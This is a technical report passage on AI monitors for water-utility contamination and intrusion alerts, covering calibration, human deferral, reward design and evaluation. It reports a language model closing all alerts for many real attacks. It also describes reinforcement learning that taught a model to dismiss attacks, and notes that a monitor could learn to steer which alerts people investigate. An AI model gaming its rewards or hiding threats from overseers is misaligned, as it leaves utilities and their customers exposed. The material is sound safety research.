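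Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured both sides of this trade-off. The study simulates a large technology company, modelled on what Google has published about its systems, with 200 employees and 26 types of attack. It also includes innocent activity that resembles attacks, such as engineers using emergency access. Because the study did not simulate a utility, its trade-offs apply to utilities better than its numbers do.

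The main test of the language model included 73 attacks over a day and a half. Ordinary detection software found 39 of them and raised about 33 false alarms a day. A language model then read each alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background information such as the employee's role and usual hours. It could close any alert it judged harmless. Depending on the model, this removed about 90 per cent of the false alarms, leaving around three a day. But it also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks (31 to 44 per cent), so analysts would never have been told about them.

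A rule that a person must approve every shut-off would not have prevented this, because the model's harmful decisions were to dismiss alerts. Those decisions are usually less visible than shut-offs.

Canale also simulated two policies for responding to the 73 attacks. Under the first, a person reviewed every alert. Under the second, the system immediately isolated the affected account or machine if the model was at least 80 per cent confident of an attack, closed alerts that the model classified as harmless, and sent the rest to a person.

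| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment was three times as fast but stopped about half as many attacks. The median times cover different sets of attacks, so they don't show how much sooner automatic containment would have ended the same attack. The human delays came from an assumed distribution, and the simulated reviewers appear to make no mistakes. Real analysts with 76 alerts a day would probably show some of the automation bias and fatigue described above, which would narrow the gap in attacks stopped.

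Of the system's 16 automatic actions a day, two were against innocent activity, such as an engineer dealing with an incident. Requiring 95 per cent confidence reduced the mistakes only to 1.3 a day. One wrong action in eight may be tolerable when the result is a locked laptop, but the proportion was that low because the simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day. A utility with the same two mistakes a day and one real attack a year would make 730 mistakes for every attack.

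#### Training the model made it dismiss more

Canale then trained a small language model on labelled alerts and tested it on types of attack it had not seen. After one round of learning from correct answers, the model wrongly closed 36 per cent of the alerts about these attacks. Canale continued the training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. In all six runs the model got worse, wrongly closing between 43 and 86 per cent. A second round of learning from correct answers, without reinforcement learning, reduced the figure to 13 per cent.

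The rewards probably explain this. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing a real attack. Sending an alert to a person earned 0.5 points if it was an attack and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability of an attack, closing an alert earns 1 − 2p points on average and sending it to a person earns 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 40 per cent. A utility with a similar scoring scheme would train its monitor to dismiss an alarm with a 39 per cent chance of being real, even though a notice to customers can be justified at 0.3 per cent.

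Canale calls this explanation a hypothesis. Raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5 lowers the break-even point to about 15 per cent, but it helped in only one of two runs. In a single run where the first round of training had included every type of attack, reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 27 to 16 per cent. The trained models also gave 90 per cent as their confidence in every answer, so a rule that used it could not separate the doubtful cases.

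#### Limiting what the model may close

Limiting the model's authority worked better. In Canale's recommended design, serious alerts go straight to analysts, and the model may close other alerts only if it is at least 90 per cent confident that they are harmless. The detection software also links evidence about related people and machines, so most attacks produce several alerts.

In three simulated worlds, this software found 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts whatever the model decided. The model, Google's Gemini 4, dismissed none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from about 18 a day to 6. It closed 109 alerts that contained signs of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. In three new worlds, it dismissed 4 of the 23 attacks that it could have kept from analysts. Across all six worlds, it dismissed 4 of 48 such attacks, or about 8 per cent.

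The limits couldn't recover attacks that the detection software had missed. The complete system found only 17 per cent of attacks of types that the software's rules had not been tuned for, compared with 88 per cent of familiar types. A water utility could use the same design by sending a person every alert that suggests a fast poison and letting the model close only weak alerts of familiar types, but unfamiliar contaminants would still be the main danger.

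For now, it is sensible to require a person to decide whether to close a district's only main, because the evidence for such a closure is usually weak and an operator with the pump logs can often improve on it in the time available. Requiring a person to decide every case as it arises would be too strict. When harm would happen before anyone could respond, or the action would have almost no effect on customers, a person can decide in advance by setting limits on what the monitor may do.

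### What the rules require

The voluntary December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies leans towards leaving decisions to people. Besides warning against using language models for safety decisions, the agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety, maintain the manual skills that staff could lose by relying on AI, and design systems so that an AI failure doesn't disrupt the service.

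The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias, although awareness alone may do little to reduce that bias. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act doesn't ban fully automatic operation. A monitor that closes a valve by itself could comply if people can supervise and interrupt it.

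According to the Act's preamble, components meant only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components, so software that looks only for intruders may fall outside Article 14 while a contamination monitor falls within it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but this year the European Parliament and member states' governments backed a delay to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

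In the United States, a utility must consult the regulator about public notices as soon as practical, and within 24 hours at most. This requirement doesn't cover who or what may close a valve, and a fast poison could do most of its harm long before the 24 hours are up.

The time limit runs from when the utility learns of the situation. It is unclear whether an alarm that nobody has read counts as the utility learning of it, so a utility should not rely on an unread message to gain time. The rule's examples include a significant interruption of key treatment processes, so a monitor that shuts down a treatment plant on a false alarm could itself trigger the utility's duty to call the regulator.

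## Training a monitor to defer when it should

A monitor that defers leaves a case to a person instead of deciding it. To do this well, it needs reliable probabilities and a rule for which cases to pass on. The rule takes only simple arithmetic, but the probabilities are much harder to get right because a utility has almost no real contamination events to train the monitor on.

### What calibration means

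A monitor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen. For every probability q that it gives:

P(real event | stated probability is q) = q

Of 1,000 alerts that it rates at 2 per cent, about 20 should be real.

A calibrated monitor can still be useless. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 alerts are real, and that three monitors rate them all.

| Monitor | Stated probabilities | Real events | Brier score |
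|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% for every alert | 20 of 1,000 | 0.0196 |
| B | 16% for 100 alerts, 0.4% for the other 900 | 16 of 100, 4 of 900 | 0.0174 |
| C | 50% for the same 100 alerts, 5% for the other 900 | 16 of 100, 4 of 900 | 0.0309 |

The Brier score is the average of (q − y)², where y is 1 for a real event and 0 otherwise, so a lower score is better. A and B are both calibrated, but A doesn't distinguish between alerts. C separates the alerts as well as B, but its probabilities are so exaggerated that it scores worse than A.

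If the true probability is p and the monitor reports q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p, so the monitor gets the best expected score by reporting honest probabilities. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

### Errors that a good average can hide

The Brier score barely penalises mistakes at low probabilities. Rating an alert at 0.1 per cent when the true probability is 2 per cent adds 0.00036 to the expected score, about as much as rating it at 52 per cent when the true probability is 50. The first mistake matters far more to a utility, because a do-not-drink notice is justified at 2 per cent but not at 0.1 per cent. The logarithmic score, which is −log q for a real event and −log(1 − q) otherwise, penalises the first mistake about 50 times as heavily as the second. This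 makes it a better choice for rare dangers. Engineers have to cap it, though, because one real event rated at zero would make the score infinite.

Researchers most often report the expected calibration error. They sort the stated probabilities into bins, commonly ten of equal width, and measure the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency. They average these gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. The lowest bin, from 0 to 10 per cent, contains all the thresholds calculated earlier for notices and isolation in the district of 20,000 people.

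Suppose a monitor gives 9,000 alerts a 1 per cent chance of being real, and 62 of them are real (0.7 per cent). It gives another 1,000 a 0.2 per cent chance, and 30 of those are real (3 per cent). If both groups fall into the same bin, the calibration error is zero, because the average rating is 0.92 per cent and 92 of the 10,000 alerts are real. Yet the monitor would recommend no notice for the 1,000 alerts most likely to be real. For cautious uses, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin, but that is also zero here. Narrower bins at the low end would separate the two groups and show the error.

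Average calibration error can also hide poor performance on rare events when quiet periods far outnumber them. *EVEREST* (2026), a system that forecasts solar flares, had a calibration error of 0.0097 on 71,625 periods without a flare and 0.4236 on 104 periods with one. Their weighted average is about 0.01, which looks excellent. Splitting the data by outcome exaggerates the problem, since even a perfect forecaster gives some real events a low probability, but the average is still almost useless for judging the flare forecasts. In theory and simulations, *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) found that calibration gets worse as one class becomes rarer.

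A language model can estimate its accuracy well on average but badly on particular tasks. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) inferred eight models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often they passed decisions to a person. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80 per cent, close to its actual accuracy of 78 per cent. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loan applications and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments. A utility that checked only the average would miss these errors.

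### The deferral band

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should decline to decide. If every error carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of c, the machine should decide only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. A contamination monitor needs a version with different penalties for different errors, because missing a real event is much worse than isolating clean water.

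In the district of 20,000 people, F (the harm of a needless isolation) is 1 and H (the net harm that isolation prevents in a real event) is 49. Suppose a perfect reviewer answers at once, and each review costs 0.3 units in time and attention. If p is the probability of contamination, the expected losses are:

- **Isolate:** (1 − p) × 1
- **Do nothing:** p × 49
- **Defer:** 0.3

Deferring is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.3 ÷ 49, or about 0.6 per cent. It is better than isolating when 1 − p is above 0.3, which means p is below 70 per cent. The monitor should therefore ask when p is between these two limits.

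Real reviewers take time. If waiting removes a fraction d of the benefit of isolating, the expected loss from deferring is 0.3 + d × 49 × p. With d at 20 per cent, the band of p in which deferring is the best choice shrinks to between 0.8 and 6.5 per cent.

The upper limit falls so far because delay does harm only if the water is contaminated, so the expected loss from waiting grows with p. At 3 per cent, the expected loss is 0.59 units from asking and 0.97 from isolating at once, so the monitor should ask. At 10 per cent, the losses are 1.28 and 0.90, so it should isolate at once, even though the reviewer might have prevented a needless isolation. If the delay removes more than about 69 per cent of the benefit of isolating, the monitor should never ask.

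Reviewers' mistakes narrow the band too.

| Reviewer | Defer between |
|---|---|
| Perfect and immediate | 0.6% and 70% |
| Perfect, but the delay loses 20% of H | 0.8% and 6.5% |
| Immediate, but misses 10% of real events and approves 5% of needless isolations | 0.8% and 11% |
| Both slow and fallible | 1.0% and 4.4% |

These limits are only as reliable as the monitor's probability estimates. A monitor that overstates risk threefold would rate a 3 per cent risk at 9 per cent and, with the slow but perfect reviewer, close the main without asking. Until a utility has tested its monitor's estimates, the monitor should ignore the upper limit and ask a person before every action that cuts people off.

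### Correcting probabilities after training

The simplest way to improve a monitor's probabilities is to correct them after training. Engineers set aside investigated alerts not used in training, compare the model's scores with what happened, and fit a curve that converts each score into an observed frequency. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, while isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls. Neither reverses the model's ranking of the alerts.

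Correcting a monitor's calibration matters most after engineers balance the training data, which they often do when one class is rare. They either discard common cases or invent rare ones. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested both methods on five public datasets. In the most unbalanced dataset, with 70 common cases for each rare one, discarding cases raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395, mainly because it left only about 50 training examples. Inventing rare cases raised the error much less. Platt scaling then cut the average error of the models trained with invented cases from 0.061 to 0.021, which was better than leaving the data unbalanced.

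Training a contamination monitor on balanced data can greatly inflate its probability estimates. If contamination is present in 1 record in 10,000, but engineers train the model on equal numbers of clean and contaminated records, its odds will be about 10,000 times too high. When it reports a 90 per cent chance of contamination, the true chance is about 0.09 per cent. If the engineers balanced the data only by discarding clean records at random, they can correct the estimate by dividing the odds by 10,000. Liu found that this kind of correction fails when engineers have added invented rare cases, because those cases change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. Simulated contamination could well cause the same problem.

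Engineers can instead account for the relative harm of errors during training, for example by counting each missed event 49 times as heavily as each false alarm. The output is then no longer a probability. With those weights, an ideal model outputs 50 per cent when the true probability is 2 per cent, so the right threshold for isolating the district is an output of 50 per cent. An operator who mistook the output for a probability and isolated at 2 per cent would apply the weighting twice and cut off the district at a true probability of 0.04 per cent.

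The costs F and H vary from one alert to the next, so it is better to train the model to estimate only p and apply the costs when an alert arrives. Engineers can then update the costs without retraining the model.

### Learning where the reviewer is weak

Chow's rule gives every deferral the same penalty. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced that fixed penalty with the reviewer's expected error on each case, and called the method learning to defer. In their example, a model is poor at recognising an unpigmented form of skin cancer. It would normally pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

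The simpler version of their method learns two thresholds and defers on cases that fall between them, like the band above. A more flexible version also uses the details of each case, so it can learn that a reviewer is unreliable with one kind of alert and good with another. In one experiment, Madras and colleagues simulated a reviewer with extra information, then reversed 30 per cent of the reviewer's decisions about one group of people. The model learned to defer less often for that group. The best combinations of model and reviewer were more accurate than either alone.

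Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, simplified the training by adding "defer" to the list of answers the model can give. Each training example needs the correct answer and the reviewer's answer. Training rewards the model for giving the correct answer, and also for deferring if the reviewer was right. With enough data, a flexible enough model learns to defer whenever the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to be right. In their image tests, a model trained with a method based on Madras and colleagues' learned never to defer. Its errors on the training images fell towards zero while the reviewer's stayed the same, so deferring never appeared to improve the results.

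A utility can't just count how often the model and the reviewer are each right, as Mozannar and Sontag do in their main experiments. If the probability of contamination is 1 per cent, a model that answers "clean" is right 99 per cent of the time. The fallible reviewer in the table is right only 95 per cent of the time, so the model would never defer. If a miss counts 49 times as much as a needless isolation, deferring to that reviewer at 1 per cent is better, provided the answer comes quickly. Mozannar and Sontag's general framework allows errors to be weighted unequally, and a water utility would have to weight them that way.

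### Reviewers with limited time

If every alert in the band goes to a person, the total may exceed the alert budget. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, divided fraud alerts among a model and nine simulated analysts. Their system estimates the probability of fraud and each analyst's chance of being right, then assigns the alerts to minimise the total cost of mistakes without exceeding anyone's capacity. It cut that cost by 8.4 per cent on average compared with other methods. It needs only one analyst's opinion on each past case, which suits a utility where one person handles each alert.

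People also get better or worse during a shift. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulated reviewers who warm up and then tire as they work through cases, and trained a model to defer to them on the cases where they would help most. The training raises the penalty for deferring when the model defers too often and lowers it when the model defers too little. In the district, doubling the penalty for a review from 0.3 to 0.6 would narrow the band in which the monitor should defer to a perfect reviewer from 0.6–70 per cent to 1.2–40 per cent.

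*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83 per cent of healthy cases early in the morning and 72 per cent late in the morning. The paper's system tracks whether a reviewer's recent answers were correct and adjusts how often it defers to that reviewer. This works only for cases the system deferred, and only if someone later checks the answers. In a utility, a night operator who wrongly dismisses a contamination alert may never find out, so the system could record the mistake as a success.

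The best order for the review queue depends on what the monitor is allowed to do alone. If it can isolate the district without approval, review is most valuable when the probability of a real problem is about 2 per cent, because isolating and doing nothing are then equally bad. If only a person can isolate the district, an alert at 20 per cent should come far ahead of one at 2 per cent, because nothing will happen until someone reads it.

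### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control offers a guarantee that doesn't require calibrated probabilities. Engineers choose a loss, such as the share of real events that the monitor dismisses, and a limit for it, α. They run the monitor on n past events at different levels of caution and find the average loss R at each level. They then pick the least cautious level at which:

(n × R + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

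*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the expected loss on the next event will then be at most α. The proof assumes that the loss has a known maximum (here 1), that more caution never increases the loss, and that past and future events are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

A utility would have too few real events to use this guarantee. To ensure that the monitor dismisses fewer than 5 per cent of real events, the utility would need at least 19 past events, even if the monitor had caught them all. At one event every 20 years, collecting them would take 380 years. Counting all alerts instead would provide plenty of data, but the guarantee would be worthless, because a monitor that dismissed every alert would still be wrong less than 5 per cent of the time.

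Simulated incidents solve the shortage. With 2,015, the number EPA ran for Cincinnati, the monitor could miss up to 99 and still meet the limit. But the guarantee would cover only new incidents from the same simulator. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that change over time, although no extension can supply what the simulator leaves out about real contamination.

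The guarantee is also an average over both the calibration data and future cases, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit. A monitor could meet a 5 per cent limit overall while missing every release of one rare poison.

More caution can also increase the loss if extra alerts wear out the reviewers. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee then weakens by an amount roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so a utility would need many more examples. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies the same approach to an agent's choice of actions, limiting how far a new policy may depart from one already known to be safe.

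### Rewards that teach a language model to admit doubt

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning, giving 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. A guess costs nothing under that scheme, so models learn to guess confidently. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the model state its confidence q along with its answer, and changed the reward to:

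1 − (q − 1)² if the answer is correct, and −q² if it is wrong

The reward is the usual reward for correctness minus a Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model maximizes its average reward by stating a confidence of q = p. That average is p², which rises with p, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

Adding the Brier score to the reward cut a small model's calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on questions like those in training, with almost the same accuracy (62 per cent with it and 63 per cent without). On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21. But a monitor whose probabilities are off by 21 percentage points still can't distinguish a 0.3 per cent risk from a 3 per cent one, and unfamiliar contaminants matter most. Follow-up work such as *RL-ARC* (2026), which also uses the confidence a model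 expresses while reasoning, keeps the Brier score in the reward.

Damani and colleagues kept the point for a correct answer because a model rewarded only for calibration could earn a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. A contamination monitor can avoid this problem by stating the probability that the water is contaminated, since it can't choose whether the water is contaminated. But if the reward covers only investigated alerts, the monitor could learn to influence which alerts people investigate.

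#### Models that always defer or never do

A more direct approach is to reward the decision to defer. A common scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the threshold at 50 per cent, because answering earns a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the model is more likely right than wrong. At the lower edge of the perfect reviewer's band, the monitor must be 99.4 per cent confident that the water is clean before it dismisses an alert. To match that threshold, the penalty for a wrong answer would have to be about 160 points.

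Large penalties can also stop a model from learning by making it abstain too often. In the most common form of this training, the model produces several answers to the same question and learns from the differences in their rewards. If it abstains every time, the rewards are all equal and it learns nothing. *KARL* (2026) found that even the ordinary +1, 0, −1 scheme can make a model abstain so often early in training that it never recovers. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse mathematically and proposes a remedy similar to that of Damani and colleagues, in which the model always answers and states its confidence.

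Rewards can also teach a monitor to dismiss real attacks, which is probably how Canale's model learned to do so. It therefore seems safer to train the model only to estimate a probability, with a separate rule determining whether it defers.

#### Teaching the rule directly

Without training, language models differ widely in when they defer. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, GPT-5-mini tended to act on its own prediction when its chance of being right was above about 53 per cent, while the threshold for the smaller GPT-5-nano was about 91 per cent. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. Newer models may behave differently, so a utility would have to measure the threshold again whenever it changed models.

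Instructions helped only partly. The researchers told the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as asking a person, so they should ask when their accuracy was below 75 per cent. With extra time to reason, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65 to 87 per cent. For a small Qwen model, this information made almost no difference unless the model could also reason at length.

Training on worked examples did much better. The examples showed the small model how to read the expected accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the penalty for a mistake, and compare the result with the penalty for asking. It then chose correctly in essentially every test, including on a subject absent from its training and with penalty ratios of up to 50 to 1. When the prompt didn't give the expected accuracy, the model made up a figure and its score fell to about 84 per cent. It had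 learned to apply a rule that a line of ordinary code can apply, but had not learned the harder task of estimating the probability.

### Few real events, and labels that depend on who looked

If investigators check 1,000 alerts and find no real event, they can conclude only that the true rate of real events is probably below 0.3 per cent. Most alerts never get a reliable label because nobody investigates them thoroughly. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces a closely related problem in medicine to 1983, when statisticians showed that a test's measured accuracy is misleading if only some patients get the definitive diagnosis.

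Suppose 20 of 10,000 alerts are real. Staff investigate the 1,000 most suspicious and find ten of the real ones. If engineers label the other 9,000 as harmless, they halve the apparent base rate and teach the monitor that the kinds of alerts that staff usually ignore are never real. If they train only on the investigated alerts, the base rate appears to be 1 per cent, five times the true rate.

Learning to defer is especially vulnerable to selective labels, where the outcome is known only if a person chose to follow up the case. It needs the truth to judge the reviewer as well as the model, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) says it cannot handle such labels. In simulations of this problem, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that Madras and colleagues' method lost a particularly large amount of accuracy. The paper proposes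 treating a decision as correct when experts would consistently agree on it, but that would fail where the experts share a mistake. For example, a monitor trained this way on Milwaukee's records before 1993 would have learned that cloudy water is harmless.

Random checks work better for common faults than for rare ones. If staff investigate 1 per cent of the alerts they would normally dismiss, engineers can count each result as 100 and estimate how many dismissed alerts were real events. In the example, though, staff would check 90 alerts and have only a 10 per cent chance of finding even one of the ten missed events. Staff can also mislabel a real event as a false alarm if the contaminated water has moved on before they take a sample.

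Simulated incidents have reliable labels, but a model trained on them can learn quirks of the simulator instead of signs of contamination. Simulated readings may be too smooth, for example, or every simulated incident may start on the hour. Real networks also change after training, and *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) identifies this drift as a serious obstacle to detecting anomalies in industrial control systems.

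Engineers can reduce these problems by estimating the three quantities in Bayes' rule separately, each from its best source, instead of training one model to learn everything from labels. Years of real data show how often a signal appears when nothing is wrong. Simulations give a rough estimate of how often contamination would produce it. People have to set the base rate, as a range, because no dataset contains it. If the simulated estimate later proves wrong by a factor of three, engineers can correct it and see how the decision changes, whereas the same mistake would be almost impossible to find in a single trained model.

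### What researchers have tried on utility data

Most of these methods are still only proposals for utilities.

| Method | Where researchers tested it | Use for utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting probabilities | Credit, census and medical data, among others (Liu) | Simulated leaks only |
| Learning to defer | Images, medical and court records, and fraud alerts, mostly with simulated reviewers | A proposal |
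| Conformal risk control | Mainly mathematical results and standard machine-learning tasks | A proposal |
| Rewards for stated confidence | General-knowledge and mathematics questions (Damani and colleagues) | A proposal |
| Abstaining unless fixed checks pass | Leaks in several water networks | Tested with real leak locations but simulated pressures |

*Conformal Prediction-Driven Adaptive Sampling for Digital Water Twins* (2025) uses a related method, conformal prediction, with computer models of a water network. The method helps decide where to take measurements, not when to involve a person.

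The leak-finding system in *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks* comes closest to a monitor that defers. It simulates each possible explanation, such as a leak, a surge in demand, a faulty sensor or a closed valve, and compares the result with the measured pressures. It recommends digging only if six fixed checks pass. For example, a leak must be the most likely explanation by a clear margin, and the simulated leak must reproduce the readings. A language model reviews the evidence and can block a recommendation, but it can't approve one that has failed a check. A utility could use the same arrangement when deciding whether to isolate a district.

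Of 550 simulated events, the system acted on 223 and was correct on 214 of them. A simpler method that had to name a location for every leak was correct on only 95 of 300. On a separate public benchmark with 33 leaks, the system acted on four and was correct each time, but that is far too few to establish its accuracy. When there were enough labelled leaks to calibrate an ordinary probability threshold, the threshold was 99.4 per cent correct, compared with 97.9 per cent for the six checks. The checks are most useful when labels are missing, as they usually are for contamination.

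The system starts by assuming that leaks cause 50 per cent of all anomalies, and its probabilities depend on that assumption. This may be reasonable when a utility is already looking for a leak, but starting with contamination at 50 per cent would be dangerous, because the monitor would treat almost every pump change as contamination.

Better training would have helped very little with the small leaks in the Chinese utility's repair records. Even hypothetical pressure sensors at all 541 of the network's junctions would have detected few of them. Using the flow into each district instead, the system identified the right district for 85 of the 194 leaks and sent out no crews in 50 tests without a leak. These flows were also simulated, and the researchers next plan to try the system on live data in a working control room.

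## Testing whether a monitor defers when it should

A monitor can detect contamination well and still close valves needlessly or ask for help at the wrong times. A utility therefore has to test what the monitor and its reviewer do together, how long they take, and how their actions affect customers.

### Why accuracy misleads, and what to measure instead

Suppose the monitor for the district of 20,000 people makes a decision every two minutes for 20 years, and the water is contaminated once, for six hours. A monitor that never acts is right 99.997 per cent of the time. A second monitor has a 90 per cent chance of catching the event but also isolates the district needlessly ten times, for six hours each, so it is right only 99.965 per cent of the time. If a needless isolation does 1 unit of harm and a missed event does 49, as before, the expected loss is 49 units for the first monitor and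 14.9 for the second, so ranking them by accuracy would favour the worse one.

The share of alarms that are real is a misleading measure if the test contains far more attacks than real life does. In *Ti-iLSTM* (2026), attacks make up 45 per cent of the training and validation samples from one water benchmark and 60 per cent of the test samples from another. If 45 per cent of samples are attacks, an alarm that multiplies the odds of an attack by 100 would be right about 99 per cent of the time. If the odds of a real event in a given hour are 1 in 175,000, as assumed for Cincinnati, the same alarm would be right about one time in 1,750.

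EPA explains that scoring each reading separately also fails to show how often false alarms interrupt staff. A detector that raises one two-hour false alarm a month gets the same false-positive rate as one that raises a two-minute false alarm twice a day, even though the second interrupts staff 60 times as often.

These measures are closer to what a utility needs to know:

| Measure | What to report | Mistake it avoids |
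|---|---|---|
| Events found within the alert budget | Share of incidents found at, say, one false alarm a week | Rewarding a monitor that alarms constantly |
| Cost-weighted loss | Total harm from misses, needless actions, delays and reviews | Treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad |
| Time to a safe state | Share of incidents in which people stop drinking the water within one hour, two hours and so on | Stopping the clock when the alarm sounds |
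| Needless shut-offs per year | Number of shut-offs, customers affected and hours without service | Hiding shut-offs among harmless false alarms |
| Monitor and reviewer together | Share of real events that end in the right action | Assuming that the reviewer corrects every mistake |

An average detection time can mislead because it usually leaves out the incidents a monitor missed, so a monitor that finds only the obvious ones will look fast. Reporting the share of all incidents made safe by each deadline avoids this problem because missed incidents count as failures.

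The last measure matters because a good average score can hide an increase in missed attacks. *HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a fast AI model that sorts alarms on a simulated water network into attacks, physical faults, normal changes and sensor faults. When the model and a set of fixed rules agreed that an alarm was harmless, the system closed it. A slower language model reviewed the rest. On a new family of events, designed to resemble one another, the fast model cut the reviewer's work by 38 per cent without lowering the overall score. But 21 of the 76 alarms closed without review were attacks. The reviewer alone classed 20 of the 50 attacks as something other than harmless, while the combined system did so for only 15.

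### EPA's comparison of five detectors

EPA published the results of its Event Detection System Challenge in April 2013. It had collected a year of readings from each of six monitoring stations at four American utilities. Developers tuned their programs on the first three months of data, then submitted them without knowing what kinds of contamination EPA would simulate.

EPA ran the programs on the remaining months and on 576 simulated incidents. It created each incident by altering the real readings as laboratory tests suggested a contaminant would. Each station had 96 incidents, one for each combination of six contaminants, two concentrations, two patterns of arrival and four starting times.

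Sixteen teams registered, but eight soon withdrew and three more left after seeing poor results at one station. The remaining five teams' detectors may therefore be better than typical ones.

| Program | Stations analysed | Events detected | False alerts per station per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANARY | 6 | 70% | 0.92 |
| OptiEDS | 6 | 70% | 1.19 |
| ana::tool | 4 | 45% | 0.12 |
| BlueBox | 3 | 80% | 0.35 |
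| Event Monitor | 3 | 77% | 2.41 |

These figures can't be used to rank the programs, because the programs analysed different stations. Station F, where pumping changed often and sensors had many faults, produced about two thirds of all false alerts, and EPA has no results for ana::tool or BlueBox at that station. CANARY averaged 3.56 false alerts a day at station F and 0.10 at station E.

The developers also seem to have had different aims, with ana::tool tuned to keep alerts rare and Event Monitor tuned to catch as many events as possible. EPA therefore varied each program's alert threshold and plotted the share of events detected against the number of false alerts a week. For ana::tool at station D, allowing 1.1 false alerts a week instead of 0.97 raised detection from 42 to 53 per cent. Allowing 1.65 added only another five percentage points, so most utilities would probably stop at 1.1.

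Changing CANARY's threshold had little effect on its results. At station G, CANARY detected 85 events with 200 false alerts under one setting, and 83 events with 84 false alerts under another. Its output usually jumped straight from zero to one, so few values fell in between. A utility that wanted a different balance between detections and false alerts would have to change other settings.

No program was best at every station, even at the same number of false alerts. At station B, with 0.85 false alerts a week, BlueBox detected 90 per cent of events and CANARY detected 20 per cent. At station A, with less than one false alert a week, CANARY detected 69 per cent and BlueBox detected 35 per cent. Utilities should therefore test a monitor on their own data from each station.

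The starting time of an incident mattered just as much. At station D, ana::tool detected every incident that began at one of the four starting times, while CANARY detected none of them. At another starting time, CANARY detected 96 per cent and ana::tool detected 13 per cent. A test with only one starting time could have made either program look useless.

EPA concluded that detection was feasible because, at every station except F, more than half the events could be detected with less than one false alert a week. It thought this was probably close to a worst case, since it had deliberately chosen difficult stations and some programs had to run without their usual features. But EPA chose the concentrations partly by eye, so that the high ones would be obvious and the low ones hard to notice, and the detection rates partly reflect that choice.

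The test data also contained 13 real anomalies, such as an unexplained surge in organic carbon. CANARY found four of them and OptiEDS found eight, although each had found 70 per cent of the simulated incidents. Thirteen anomalies are too few to establish that the tools detect real events less reliably, and the real anomalies tended to be shorter than the simulated incidents. But the lower detection rates are a reason to expect a monitor to do worse on real events than on simulated ones.

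### The public test sets for attacks

Researchers who study attacks on water systems mostly use two public datasets, SWaT and BATADAL. SWaT comes from a room-sized treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) reports that the plant ran normally for seven days before researchers launched 36 attacks over four days.

One of those attacks lasted 598 minutes and all the others lasted less than 30, according to *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021). A detector that found that attack and missed the other 35 would still catch more than a third of the attack readings. The recorded times of one attack also don't match any entry in the official list.

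A plant can take a long time to settle after an attack, as *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) shows for a tank-level sensor. If the labels return to "normal" when the attack ends, a detector that correctly reports the continuing disturbance is scored as raising a false alarm.

*SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate intrusion detectors for industrial systems, adds that nobody repeated the SWaT attacks, so a detector that catches one might have done so by chance. It also notes that scores depend on whether a detector must flag every moment of an attack or flag it only once. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) found that almost no papers state which version of SWaT they used, which makes comparing them harder still.

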